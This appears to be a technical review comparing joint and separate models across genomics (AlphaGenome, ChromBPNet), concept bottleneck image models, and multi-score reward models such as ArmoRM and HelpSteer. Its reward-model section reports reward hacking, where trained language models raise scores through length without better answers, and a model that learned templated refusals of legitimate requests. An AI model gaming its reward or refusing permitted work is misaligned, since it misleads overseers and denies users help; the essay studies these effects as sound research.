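Joint models can also combine different kinds of measurement. In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reads a million letters of DNA and makes 5,930 kinds of prediction for human cells, including accessibility, gene activity and splicing, the cutting and joining of RNA. To test the value of sharing, they also trained versions whose shared trunk learned from only one group of measurements. The full model generally did better, but accessibility data alone were effective for variants that affect accessibility. Predicting effects on gene activity benefited from the full set. Leaving out any one group usually did little harm, which suggests that the groups carry overlapping information.

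This experiment does not test sharing between cell types, because each restricted version still learned many cell types together. The closest comparison is with ChromBPNet, which models one cell type and reads about 2,000 letters of DNA. AlphaGenome's score for variants that affect accessibility was 8% higher on average across five datasets. The two models were about equal at predicting the activity of sequences with deliberately introduced mutations, using AlphaGenome's accessibility output for the matching cell type. A model for one cell type can therefore perform comparably on a local task. AlphaGenome also reads far more DNA and learned from the combined predictions of many earlier models, so its advantage elsewhere need not come from sharing between cell types.

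AlphaGenome also predicted accessibility best at the finest resolution, although its predictions for variants depended much less on resolution. It improved on Borzoi by 14.7% in predicting how gene activity differs between cell types, but Avsec and colleagues still list patterns specific to a tissue or cell type as a weakness.

### Activators that look like repressors

Kempynck and colleagues describe a form of leakage that makes explanations sharper but wrong. In their cortical model, a motif called an E-box raised the predictions for interneurons, which mostly inhibit other cells, and lowered them for excitatory neurons. The attributions suggest that some protein uses the motif to close DNA in excitatory neurons. The researchers suspect instead that the model counts a sign of activity in interneurons as evidence against activity in excitatory neurons.

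The choice of training regions can create this pattern. Suppose motif A opens a region in interneurons and motif B opens it in excitatory neurons. Each occurs independently in 10% of all regions, and neither affects the other cell type. Across the whole genome, 10% of regions are open in excitatory neurons whether or not A is present, so A does not predict which ones are. But suppose the training set contains only regions open in at least one of the two cell types. Every region without A must then have B and be open in excitatory neurons, while only 10% of regions with A are. Within the training set, A is strong evidence that a region is closed in excitatory neurons, although it has no effect in those cells.

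This evidence can improve predictions only because real models recognise motif B imperfectly. A separate model for excitatory neurons would have the same reason to use motif A if it trained on the same regions. Joint training makes A easier to use, because the trunk already detects it for interneurons. Further training on cell-type-specific regions could strengthen the effect, since almost every region with A would then be closed in excitatory neurons. ChromBPNet models probably avoid much of the problem, because each trains on the open regions of its own cell type and on background DNA.

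Some negative attributions are correct, since certain proteins close DNA. An accuracy check on the same kind of regions cannot distinguish correct attributions from false ones. One could test an attribution by inserting the motif into DNA that is open in excitatory neurons and measuring accessibility in real cells. If accessibility does not fall, the motif is not a repressor, at least in that setting.

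### Checking joint models against real cells

Laboratory tests show that joint models can also learn motifs in the cell types where they matter. Kempynck and colleagues trained a joint model on human blood cells and compared the binding sites in its attributions with those found by experiments that locate proteins on DNA. For eight proteins in three cell types, the average precision was 0.75. The attributions missed many of the measured sites, but for all but one protein they recovered a much larger share when the researchers counted only sites where the protein appeared to bind DNA directly.

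They also simulated the loss of EBF1, a protein important to B cells, by mutating its motifs near one mouse gene. The predicted profile had a correlation of 0.60 with the accessibility measured in cells after another group had removed the protein. That correlation covers the whole profile, not just the change, and the correlation for untreated cells was similar (0.55). Stronger evidence is that the two regions that changed most in the real cells both contained EBF1 motifs according to the model.

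The most demanding test used a joint model of zebrafish development with 639 outputs, each for one cell type at one stage. The researchers changed random DNA over 30 rounds to find sequences that the model predicted would be open in one cell type and closed in all others. They then tested three sequences for each of three cell types in living embryos. All six sequences for heart muscle and body muscle were active specifically in the intended tissue, although those for heart muscle worked in fewer embryos. These two tissues are closely related and share several motifs, so a model that did not distinguish between them would probably have failed. Of the three sequences for the cells that line blood vessels, one was strong and specific, and another was active in the right cells but weak.

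## Perturbation tests on predictors of correlated concepts

Biologists can test a model's explanation by changing DNA in living cells. For image models, researchers can alter part of a picture and see which outputs change. Many of these tests involve concept bottleneck models, which predict human-named concepts and use those predictions to explain a final label.

### Concepts as explanations

A concept bottleneck model has two stages. A concept predictor, g, gives an image a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, such as "red fruit" or "circular fruit". A label predictor, often a single linear layer, then uses only those scores to choose a label such as "cherry". The scores serve as the explanation, and a person can correct a wrong score and see whether the label changes. Usually one network predicts all the concepts, so g is a joint model whose outputs are often strongly correlated.

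Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* that explaining a label by the "red fruit" score fails if the network predicts "red fruit" from the fruit bowl. The label predictor does use the score, but the score is evidence of a bowl. The paper defines a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that fully determines whether the concept is present. A predictor respects locality if changes outside that region do not affect its score. Locality therefore provides an unusually direct test of whether a concept predictor is faithful to its target. The test cannot be applied to age and metabolic risk, which have no such region in a blood sample.

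### Three ways to disturb an image

The harshest of Raman and colleagues' three measures searches for the most damaging change outside the local region:

(1/k) Σⱼ max |g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|

Here k is the number of concepts, g(x)ⱼ is the score for concept j, and the maximum is over all images x′ that match x inside concept j's local region. A value of 0 is ideal, and a value of 1 means that every score can go from one extreme to the other without any change inside its concept's local region.

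The second measure uses only real images, replacing x with the image that has the same true value of concept j but the most different score. The third blacks out parts of the image. Hiding concept j's region should change j's score a lot, and hiding another concept's region should change it little.

Suppose the score for "red fruit" is 0.1 + 0.3r + 0.5b, where r is 1 if a red fruit is visible and b is 1 if a bowl is. A photograph showing both has a score of 0.9. Removing the bowl lowers the score by 0.5, so the adversarial measure detects the problem. Masking also detects it, because hiding the fruit lowers the score by only 0.3. The swap measure is 0.5 if the collection includes a photograph of a red fruit without a bowl. If every red fruit is in a bowl, all the photographs of red fruit have a score of 0.9, so the swap measure is 0 and misses the problem. A single blurred photograph with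 a wrong score can also make the swap measure high.

### Depth, data and newer designs

Raman and colleagues first used simple images with a triangle or a square at each of one to eight positions. The shape at each position was independent of the others, so the network had no correlation to exploit. Networks with three to seven layers all reached perfect accuracy, but their adversarial scores were at least 0.4, and above 0.9 with seven layers. Depth increased the score even with the number of parameters held constant, though not in fully connected networks. Longer training also increased it. Neither a penalty on large weights nor adversarial training brought the score below 0.6 without reducing accuracy. However, the altered images may not resemble anything a camera would produce, so a high score does not show that a network relies on the wrong region in ordinary photographs.

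Training on half of the available concept combinations instead of a quarter improved the swap measure, reducing it to 0.06 on the simple images and 0.14 on real photographs.

The masking tests also covered CUB, a standard set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes. Raman and colleagues compared ordinary concept bottleneck models with two newer designs. Concept embedding models represent each concept as a vector, and probabilistic models represent it as a distribution over vectors. The table gives the average change in a concept's score.

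| Images | Model | Own region hidden | Another concept's region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | Ordinary | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Simple shapes | Concept embedding | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Simple shapes | Probabilistic | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| Birds | Ordinary | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds | Probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Scenes | Ordinary | 0.144 | 0.095 |
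| Scenes | Concept embedding | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Scenes | Probabilistic | 0.024 | 0.008 |

For birds, hiding the relevant part affected the model's predictions hardly more than hiding an unrelated part. In one example, the model still predicted the colour of a tail that the mask had covered.

Raman and colleagues recommend varied data, smaller networks and the two newer designs. The case for the newer designs is weak. They had lower adversarial scores on the simple shapes (0.72 and 0.64, against 1.00 for the ordinary model), but in the masking tests the ordinary model clearly distinguished the right region from the wrong one, and the newer models barely did. On the scenes, the probabilistic model responded three times as strongly to the right region, but hiding an object changed its score by only 0.024.

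### Correlated labels and shared parameters

A concept predictor can use the wrong region because the concepts are correlated in the data or because it shares parameters with other predictors. Raman and colleagues did not train separate predictors, so their experiments cannot distinguish these causes. They did prove a theorem showing that correlation alone can be enough. Suppose a model already recognises s other concepts perfectly, each of which takes a certain value in at least a fraction β of images. If each of those values predicts the new concept with an error of at most α, some rule can predict the new concept from the others with an error of at most

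α + (1 − β)ˢ

With five known concepts, α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, the error bound is about 8%. A model could therefore be about 92% accurate about a bird's tail without using the part of the image that shows it. The proof assumes the known concepts are independent. The bound can fail if they are not, because five near-copies of one concept are no more informative than one. A separate network could use the same shortcut by learning to recognise the other concepts.

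Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, compared joint and separate predictors. They generated images containing two to four of six 3D shapes, and for each of the 15 possible pairs they made a training set in which the two shapes appeared either together or not at all. They tested the models on images without that correlation, where a predictor that relies on the wrong shape makes mistakes.

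Training a separate model for each shape did not solve the main problem. When cubes and toruses (rings) always appeared together in training, the joint model recognised toruses perfectly but was only 44.0% accurate on cubes. The separate cube model was 44.1% accurate. Across all 15 pairs, separate training changed accuracy on the paired shapes by an average of only 0.3 percentage points. This is unsurprising, because the two shapes in each pair had identical training labels.

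Sharing reduced the accuracy on some shapes outside the tied pair. The table shows all six cases in which the joint model's accuracy on a shape outside the pair fell below 90%.

| Shapes that always appeared together | Other shape | Joint model | Separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube and torus | Cylinder | 77.2% | 98.3% |
| Cube and cone | Cylinder | 80.7% | 99.0% |
| Cylinder and cone | Cube | 74.2% | 93.5% |
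| Cylinder and torus | Cube | 74.6% | 90.3% |
| Sphere and torus | Icosphere | 84.8% | 99.5% |
| Torus and icosphere | Sphere | 82.3% | 99.5% |

An icosphere is a faceted ball, so the affected shape always resembled one of the tied ones. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that the joint network normally learns features that cubes and cylinders both need. If it can detect cubes from the presence of toruses, it never learns those features, and its predictions of cylinders suffer too. A lack of capacity probably does not explain the drop. The separate models had more capacity in total, since each was as large as the joint one, but the joint network still recognised cylinders well when cubes were tied to spheres or icospheres.

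With toruses and icospheres, the joint model's accuracy on icospheres fell only once the correlation reached about 0.9, or a somewhat lower value when training data were scarce. When the correlation is below 1, some images contain only one of the two shapes. Giving these images more weight in the loss raised a separate model's accuracy at a correlation of 0.94, from 71.9% to 80.6% for icospheres and from 75.6% to 83.2% for cubes.

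The labels can also encourage shortcuts, as Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. In the usual version of the bird data, every photograph of a species has the same 112 concept labels, even if a labelled part such as the tail is out of view. These labels match the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A network that recognises the species can therefore predict every label correctly without detecting any of the concepts.

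Saralajew and colleagues built a model in which each concept had its own output head and each score came from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels. With species-level labels, the highest-scoring patch was close to the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often predicted body concepts from the animal's head, which is a good guide to the species. Training on annotations of individual photographs changed the figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, although those for tails and legs remained below 10%. Separate output heads and small patches evidently do not prevent a model from using the wrong part when that part helps it predict the labels.

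Replacing the separate heads with one shared head lowered concept accuracy from 95.8% to 82.5% on a standard image network. The drop would probably be smaller in ordinary models, because the scoring rule in this test made concepts in the same patch compete for a single direction in the shared features. Both versions shared the layers below the heads, so the test only partly compared joint and separate training.

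### Leakage through the scores

A concept score can also carry information about something other than its concept, which is called concept leakage. Scores of 0.8 and 0.9 both indicate that a concept is present, but the label predictor might use the difference to infer something else. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a score for a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks) that also carries information about its stage (how far it has spread). The two are correlated, but doctors define and assess them separately.

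Parisini and colleagues measure how much extra information concept i's score contains about the label with

|I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)| / H(y)

Here cᵢ is the true concept, ĉᵢ is its predicted score, and y is the label. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is how much knowing the concept or its score reduces that uncertainty. If the true grade removes 20% of the uncertainty about a diagnosis and the predicted score removes 50%, the leakage is 0.3. A similar measure compares pairs of predicted concepts with the corresponding pairs of true ones.

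Leakage can be impossible to detect from accuracy alone. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of 3D shapes, and both predicted every concept and label correctly. When they replaced the predicted concept scores with the true values, one model stayed perfect, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points because it had learned to depend on extra information in the scores. This second model had trained with a tenth as much weight on the concept errors, relative to the label error, as the first. Leakage also tended to increase when the list of concepts was incomplete or the label predictor was too simple for the task.

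In these results, "joint training" means training the concepts together with the label, so they do not compare one network for all concepts with one network per concept. Leakage between concepts may still matter to that comparison. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that concepts whose scores leak more information about the label also tend to leak more about one another, and that models leak less information through concepts they detect well.

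Newer designs can make leakage worse. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), leakage about the label was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.108 for a probabilistic one. Each figure comes from one training run, but the results are another reason to doubt Raman and colleagues' advice. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the relevant body part in bird photographs and found that a concept embedding model's scores fell by only 0.034 on average, although its predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. Someone reading the scores would have had little sign that the model had lost evidence it was using.

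Converting each score to yes or no removes most leakage but does not make the model use the right part of the image. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested three models of this kind, which were 96% accurate on bird concepts and had almost no leakage. When an image was edited to replace one of a bird's attributes, the models detected the new attribute only 31% to 34% of the time. Grad-CAM maps placed 34% to 38% of their weight on the correct body part. A more detailed variant of Grad-CAM placed 65% to 68% there, so the share depends heavily on the attribution method.

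Other recent methods are meant to fix these problems during training. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reduces leakage by penalizing how much information the concept scores keep about the image. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) addresses locality by training the model on marked regions. For concepts that occupy less than 1% of the image, its attributions fell in the correct region 83.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% to 52.1% for three other models. Training on marked regions is probably the most direct remedy, but it requires someone to mark them.

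### Resisting the urge to share

Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014), in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, proposed a remedy that needs only a list of related attributes. If most furry animals in the training images are brown, a model may learn "brown" when it should learn "furry". They put attributes into groups, such as colours and textures, and encouraged attributes to use the same inputs only within a group. Their linear model minimises

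L(W) + λ Σ_d Σ_g √(Σ_{m∈g} w_dm²)

Here L is the prediction error, W contains all the weights, w_dm is the weight of input d for attribute m, and g runs over the groups. The penalty is the square-root version of the multi-task lasso when there is a single group, and gives separate lassos when there is one group per attribute.

Suppose "brown" and "furry" always occur together in training, and a colour input and a texture input predict both equally well. If "red" already has a weight of 1 on the colour input, giving "brown" the same weight on that input raises the penalty from 1 to √2, an increase of 0.41. Giving "brown" a weight of 1 on the texture input would add 1, so "brown" uses the colour input. Another texture attribute, such as "spotted", can lead "furry" to use the texture input in the same way. If all the attributes were in one group, "furry" would get the same reduction in added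 penalty on the colour input.

When groups do not overlap, as in the experiments by Jayaraman and colleagues, both the error and the penalty split into one part per group. The method is then equivalent to training a separate joint model for each group, so the groups do not compete for inputs, although Jayaraman and colleagues describe them that way. The penalty for using an input for "furry" is the same whether or not "brown" also uses it. Any separation between the two comes from the attributes each is grouped with.

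The tests covered images of birds, other animals and a mix of objects. "Unusual" images are those that break the pattern for their category, such as an albino elephant, which is not grey. The table shows mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks images with an attribute above those without it. The first column gives results for training with an ordinary penalty on squared weights.

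| Test images | Separate models | Separate lassos | Multi-task lasso | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, new species | 18.4% | 17.8% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Birds, unusual | 27.1% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 29.6% |
| Birds, familiar species | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 26.5% |
| Animals, new categories | 53.7% | 52.7% | 53.8% | 55.0% |
| Animals, familiar categories | 66.9% | 61.8% | 60.2% | 64.8% |
| Objects, new categories | 27.3% | 27.1% | 26.0% | 29.9% |
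| Objects, unusual | 28.5% | 29.3% | 29.3% | 33.2% |
| Objects, familiar categories | 37.7% | 31.8% | 25.6% | 30.2% |

The grouped model did best on every set of new or unusual images. In examples from the bird data, it also relied more often on the correct body part, using the wing to detect "brown wing" where a separate model used the head.

The groups came from people's knowledge of the attributes, which the other methods lacked. Jayaraman and colleagues report on their project page that most reasonable groupings worked. *Multi-task CNN Model for Attribute Prediction* (Abdulnabi, Wang and colleagues, 2016) adapted the idea to deep networks and allowed groups to overlap. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adjusted the directions that represent concepts inside a trained network so that they were at right angles to one another. This made it easier to add or remove one concept without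 affecting correlated ones, but it does not ensure that the network detects each concept from the correct part of the image.

### When correlated cues are useful

Using correlated cues may simply be good prediction. If a bird's tail is hidden, its head is the best available evidence about the tail. The results on familiar categories partly support this. Separate models that could exploit correlations did better than the grouped model on familiar animals, and much better on familiar objects (37.7% against 30.2%). *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) also found that correcting a model's concept scores improved its labels more when the concepts were more strongly correlated.

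Jayaraman and colleagues reply that training data cover only a fraction of the possible combinations of attributes, so the correlations may not hold for new objects. Many uses also require the model to detect the named property itself. Someone who searches for pointed shoes does not want black shoes that aren't pointed, however often the two attributes occurred together in training. The same applies to explanations, because a person who corrects a "red fruit" score after looking at the fruit expects the model to treat the correction as information about the fruit.

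A model can still use correlations if it does so in a separate, visible step. It could first score each concept from its own region and then revise the scores using known relationships between concepts. A reader could then see that the tail's colour was a guess based on the head. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) provides some support for this. Its model represents dependencies between concepts explicitly, and two tests showed no sign that this caused leakage. The tests did not measure which parts of the image the scores came from.

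## Reward models that score several qualities at once

Reward models can have much the same structure as concept bottleneck models. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score for the answer. A language model is then trained to produce answers that score higher. If high scores don't track real quality, this training can raise the scores without improving the answers, which researchers call reward hacking. A common example is a language model that gives needlessly long answers because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores.

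Most reward models give a single score. They learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred, by minimising

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here r is the score, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. A multi-score model instead has a head for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The heads share one trunk, usually a language model, and learn from ratings of each quality. The total score is a weighted sum of the heads' scores.

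The separate scores explain the total. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a high total that is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. A reader could see that length counts too much and reduce its weight. The weighted scores add up exactly to the total, as in an additive model, but each score comes from a trunk that nobody can read directly. The helpfulness score might rise with length, in which case giving verbosity no weight would not remove the bias. The direct test is to lengthen an answer, keep everything else the same, and record which scores change.

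### How well human ratings separate the qualities

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected separate ratings of each quality for *HelpSteer* because models trained on overall preferences can learn to favour long but unhelpful answers. Their follow-up, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), covers 21,362 answers. At least three annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities. The table shows how strongly each quality correlated with helpfulness and how well annotators agreed on its ratings.

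| Quality | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Annotator agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

In HelpSteer2, correctness accounts for 89% of the variance in helpfulness. One function could predict both ratings almost equally well, so training puts little pressure on the two heads to differ. Verbosity is nearly unrelated to helpfulness, so training puts much more pressure on a model to learn separate functions for those two.

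Part of the 0.94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness probably comes from the annotators rather than the answers. Agreement between annotators was 0.79 for both qualities. If the final ratings average three annotators, their reliability is roughly 3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79), or 0.92. If the errors on the two qualities were independent, the correlation could not exceed about 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. The observed correlation is higher, so an annotator who overrated an answer's helpfulness probably tended to overrate its correctness too, which psychologists call a halo effect.

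Language models supply many of the ratings that train reward models, and they also show a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how strongly a rater's leftover errors on different qualities of an essay correlate. On one set of essays, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters, and the median for 12 language models was 0.19. On another set, they were 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans and 0.37 for the models. One precaution is to have the judge consider one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main runs.

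Ratings of different qualities can be strongly correlated and still contain some distinct information. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied people's ratings of answers from 21 language models. The models' average ratings on seven qualities were strongly correlated, but people who cared more about a quality also gave higher overall ratings to models that others had rated highly on it. The effect averaged 0.93 when the researchers paired each priority with its own quality and −0.06 when they paired it with a different one. It shrank but did not disappear when they removed what the seven ratings had in common.

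In the same data, people rated longer answers as more factual and informative. A head that predicts these ratings accurately therefore has to use length, or something correlated with it. An explanation of its score would be faithful to what people perceive but not necessarily to how factual the answer is.

### ArmoRM and its verbosity correction

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, a reward model that gives 19 scores learned from eight datasets. They took the trunk of a reward model already trained on overall preferences, froze it, and fitted each score by linear regression on its output. With a frozen trunk, fitting the 19 regressions together gives the same weights as fitting them one by one. Any general impression that the scores share must therefore come from the ratings or the trunk's earlier training, not from fitting the scores jointly.

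Each answer had ratings only from its own dataset. The researchers also kept near-duplicate qualities as separate scores, including helpfulness rated by people and helpfulness rated by GPT-4.

A small network called the gate reads the prompt and assigns the 19 scores nonnegative weights that add up to 1. It can give safety more weight for a dangerous request than for a maths problem. The gate learns its weights from pairs of answers, one of which a person or a language model preferred. These pairs may not determine the weights well when two scores are nearly the same. If helpfulness and correctness never differ by more than 0.02, moving a weight of 0.6 from one to the other changes the total by at most 0.012. Most of a total could then come from helpfulness in one training run and from correctness in another.

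Most of the scores were highly correlated with the verbosity score, which ArmoRM had learned from the original HelpSteer ratings. Nonnegative weights would have carried this bias into the total, so Wang, Xiong and colleagues replaced each score with

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity

They chose λᵢ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with the verbosity score on UltraFeedback, a set of answers rated by GPT-4. If gᵢ is the gate's weight for score i, the total is

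Σ gᵢrᵢ − (Σ gᵢλᵢ) r_verbosity

The second term is an explicit penalty on verbosity, and a reader can see its size for any prompt.

However, removing a correlation does not remove an effect. Suppose a score equals C + 0.5V, where C is correctness and V is verbosity, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation in the reference data is −0.5. The score's covariance with verbosity is then −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so a correction based on ordinary correlation changes nothing, and padding an answer still raises the score. If the score is instead C alone and the correlation is 0.5, then λ is 0.5 and the correction subtracts 0.5V. Padding now lowers the score, although length had no effect on it before the correction. The correction can also penalise detail that makes an answer more useful.

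Wang, Xiong and colleagues tested only accuracy. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the preference model that supplied its trunk. They did not lengthen answers to see whether the correction worked or which of the 19 scores changed.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, came closer to the direct test. They had a language model rewrite an answer to change one attribute, then rewrite the result to change it back, and compared the scores of the two rewrites. This comparison cancels the side effects of rewriting. Suppose lengthening an answer adds 1 to its score, but the rewrite also corrects typos, which adds 2. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 3, while comparing the two rewrites, both without typos, gives 1. The method assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions and simply add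 to the score. *RATE* applied it to ArmoRM, including for length, but measured only the effect on the total score.

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) examined ArmoRM's internal components using pairs of answers about helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. For each topic, Nadaf listed the ten components that contributed most to the score. The overlap between these lists was 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM and 0.82 to 1.00 in a single-score model, which suggests that ArmoRM handles the topics more separately. But Nadaf averaged ArmoRM's 19 heads instead of comparing them, and a component's contribution did not predict the effect of altering it (the average rank correlation was −0.03). The test of length used only three pairs of answers.

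### Training preference and quality heads together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, jointly trained a model with one head for overall preference and others for separate qualities. The losses from both kinds of head update the shared trunk. The preference pairs and the rated answers can come from different datasets. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, where guessing would score about 50%.

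| Base model and preference pairs | Preference head, alone | Preference head, joint | Quality heads, alone | Quality heads, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2% | 72.8% | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2% | 71.0% | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3% | 79.8% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 79.9% |

The joint models were trained on both datasets and each separate model on only one, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. In a better-controlled test, the researchers derived the preferences from the quality ratings. Joint training still raised the quality heads' accuracy from 51.3% to 56.8% on one dataset and from 50.0% to 56.3% on another. As elsewhere, the benefit depended on the balance between the losses, and extreme weights removed it for one head or the other.

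A comparison with a stronger base model found no such benefit from extra quality scores. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one 70-billion-parameter model on all five HelpSteer2 ratings and another on helpfulness alone. The comparison again tested only accuracy, with the five-score model reaching 92.4% on RewardBench and the helpfulness model 93.0%.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also offer two theorems. The first is that the average quality score is at least c times the preference score, minus a constant ε. They assume that the qualities, taken together, do not correlate negatively with preference, and the result does not show whether any single head measures its own quality. Since the scores are bounded, some ε always satisfies the inequality, so the result is informative only when ε is small. The second theorem is that joint training reduces both heads'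 errors, because each dataset adds information about the shared trunk. Here they assume that one trunk can fit every target, which rules out a major cause of negative transfer.

Their results on RM-Bench, another benchmark, come closest to testing how length affects separate scores. In its easy pairs, the better answer is detailed and the worse one is concise, while its hard pairs reverse this. If better content raises a score by c and detailed style raises it by s, the gap between the two answers is c + s on easy pairs and c − s on hard ones, so s is half the difference between these gaps. In a third set of pairs, both answers have the same style, so the gap is c. The table applies this to their reported averages, in normalised units.

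| Score | Better content, quality heads alone | Better content, joint | Detailed style, quality heads alone | Detailed style, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.08 | 0.43 | −0.19 | 0.15 |
| Correctness | 0.00 | 0.43 | −0.32 | −0.01 |
| Coherence | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Complexity | 0.17 | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Verbosity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

When the quality heads were trained alone, the correctness score responded to style but not to content. In the joint model, helpfulness, correctness and coherence responded mainly to content, and complexity only to style. This is fairly good evidence that the joint model's scores better reflected the qualities they are named after. The exception is verbosity, whose score fell for detailed answers. A reversed scale might explain the drop, but the paper does not mention one. The detailed answers were also more informative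 as well as longer, so this test did not change length alone. Helpfulness and correctness responded identically to content, as expected from ratings that correlate at 0.94.

### Multi-score models in 2026

Newer designs differ in how much the heads can influence one another. *IntelliAsk* (2026) presents a reward model that scores research questions for effort, evidence and grounding. Training adds up the three losses, but the trunk is frozen and each quality has its own head, so this amounts to training the heads separately on the same features. The reported results measure how well the heads match human labels, not how they respond to a change in one quality of a question.

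For models that read images as well as text, *Pragma-VL* (2026) uses a reward model with one head for helpfulness, one for harmlessness, and a third that combines them. A language model trained with a single-head reward model learned to give templated refusals to both harmful and legitimate requests. The multi-head design avoided this and had the best results for both helpfulness and harmlessness. These results concern the language model's behaviour after training, so they don't show whether the harmlessness score would stay the same if only helpfulness changed.

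*BiasReducer* (2026) corrects for an attribute such as length by editing the reward head itself. It finds the direction in the trunk's output that varies with the attribute, then changes the head's weights along that direction. It chooses the edit that changes the scores most without reducing accuracy by more than a fixed amount. Like ArmoRM's earlier verbosity correction, it relies on correlations in a dataset, so it may also remove useful information that correlates with length.

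### An aid to oversight or one general impression

The best evidence that separate scores help oversight comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues' study of reward hacking. They trained a language model against an ordinary preference model and tracked its answers with the joint model's quality heads. Complexity and verbosity rose, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. Scores from a larger reward model, used as a reference, also fell. A single score could have revealed this decline, but the separate scores also suggested what had gone wrong. When the joint model's preference head supplied the reward, all five quality scores rose. This is weaker evidence because the same trunk produced both the reward and the quality scores.

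Quality scores are also easier to interpret on their own. In HelpSteer2, a helpfulness score of 4 means the answer is perfectly helpful, whatever the prompt. Scores from a pure preference model can be compared only between answers to the same prompt, and those from Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' best model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65.

The case against using these scores as explanations is that many of them repeat one general impression. Annotators' ratings already overlap heavily, and ArmoRM computes all its scores from a trunk trained on overall preference. A score can also carry information about other qualities, much as in concept leakage. HelpSteer2 argues that explicitly predicting verbosity helps a model separate it from quality. But training a model to predict verbosity also encourages the trunk to represent length, which the helpfulness head can then use.

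Correlations between scores cannot establish whether the scores rely on similar internal features. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that the criteria whose scores agreed most were not always those that relied on the most similar features. On present evidence, a contrast between content and style is worth taking seriously, but a small gap between helpfulness and correctness probably means little. A much better test would be to run Reber and colleagues' pairs of rewritten answers through ArmoRM and record all 19 scores instead of the total.
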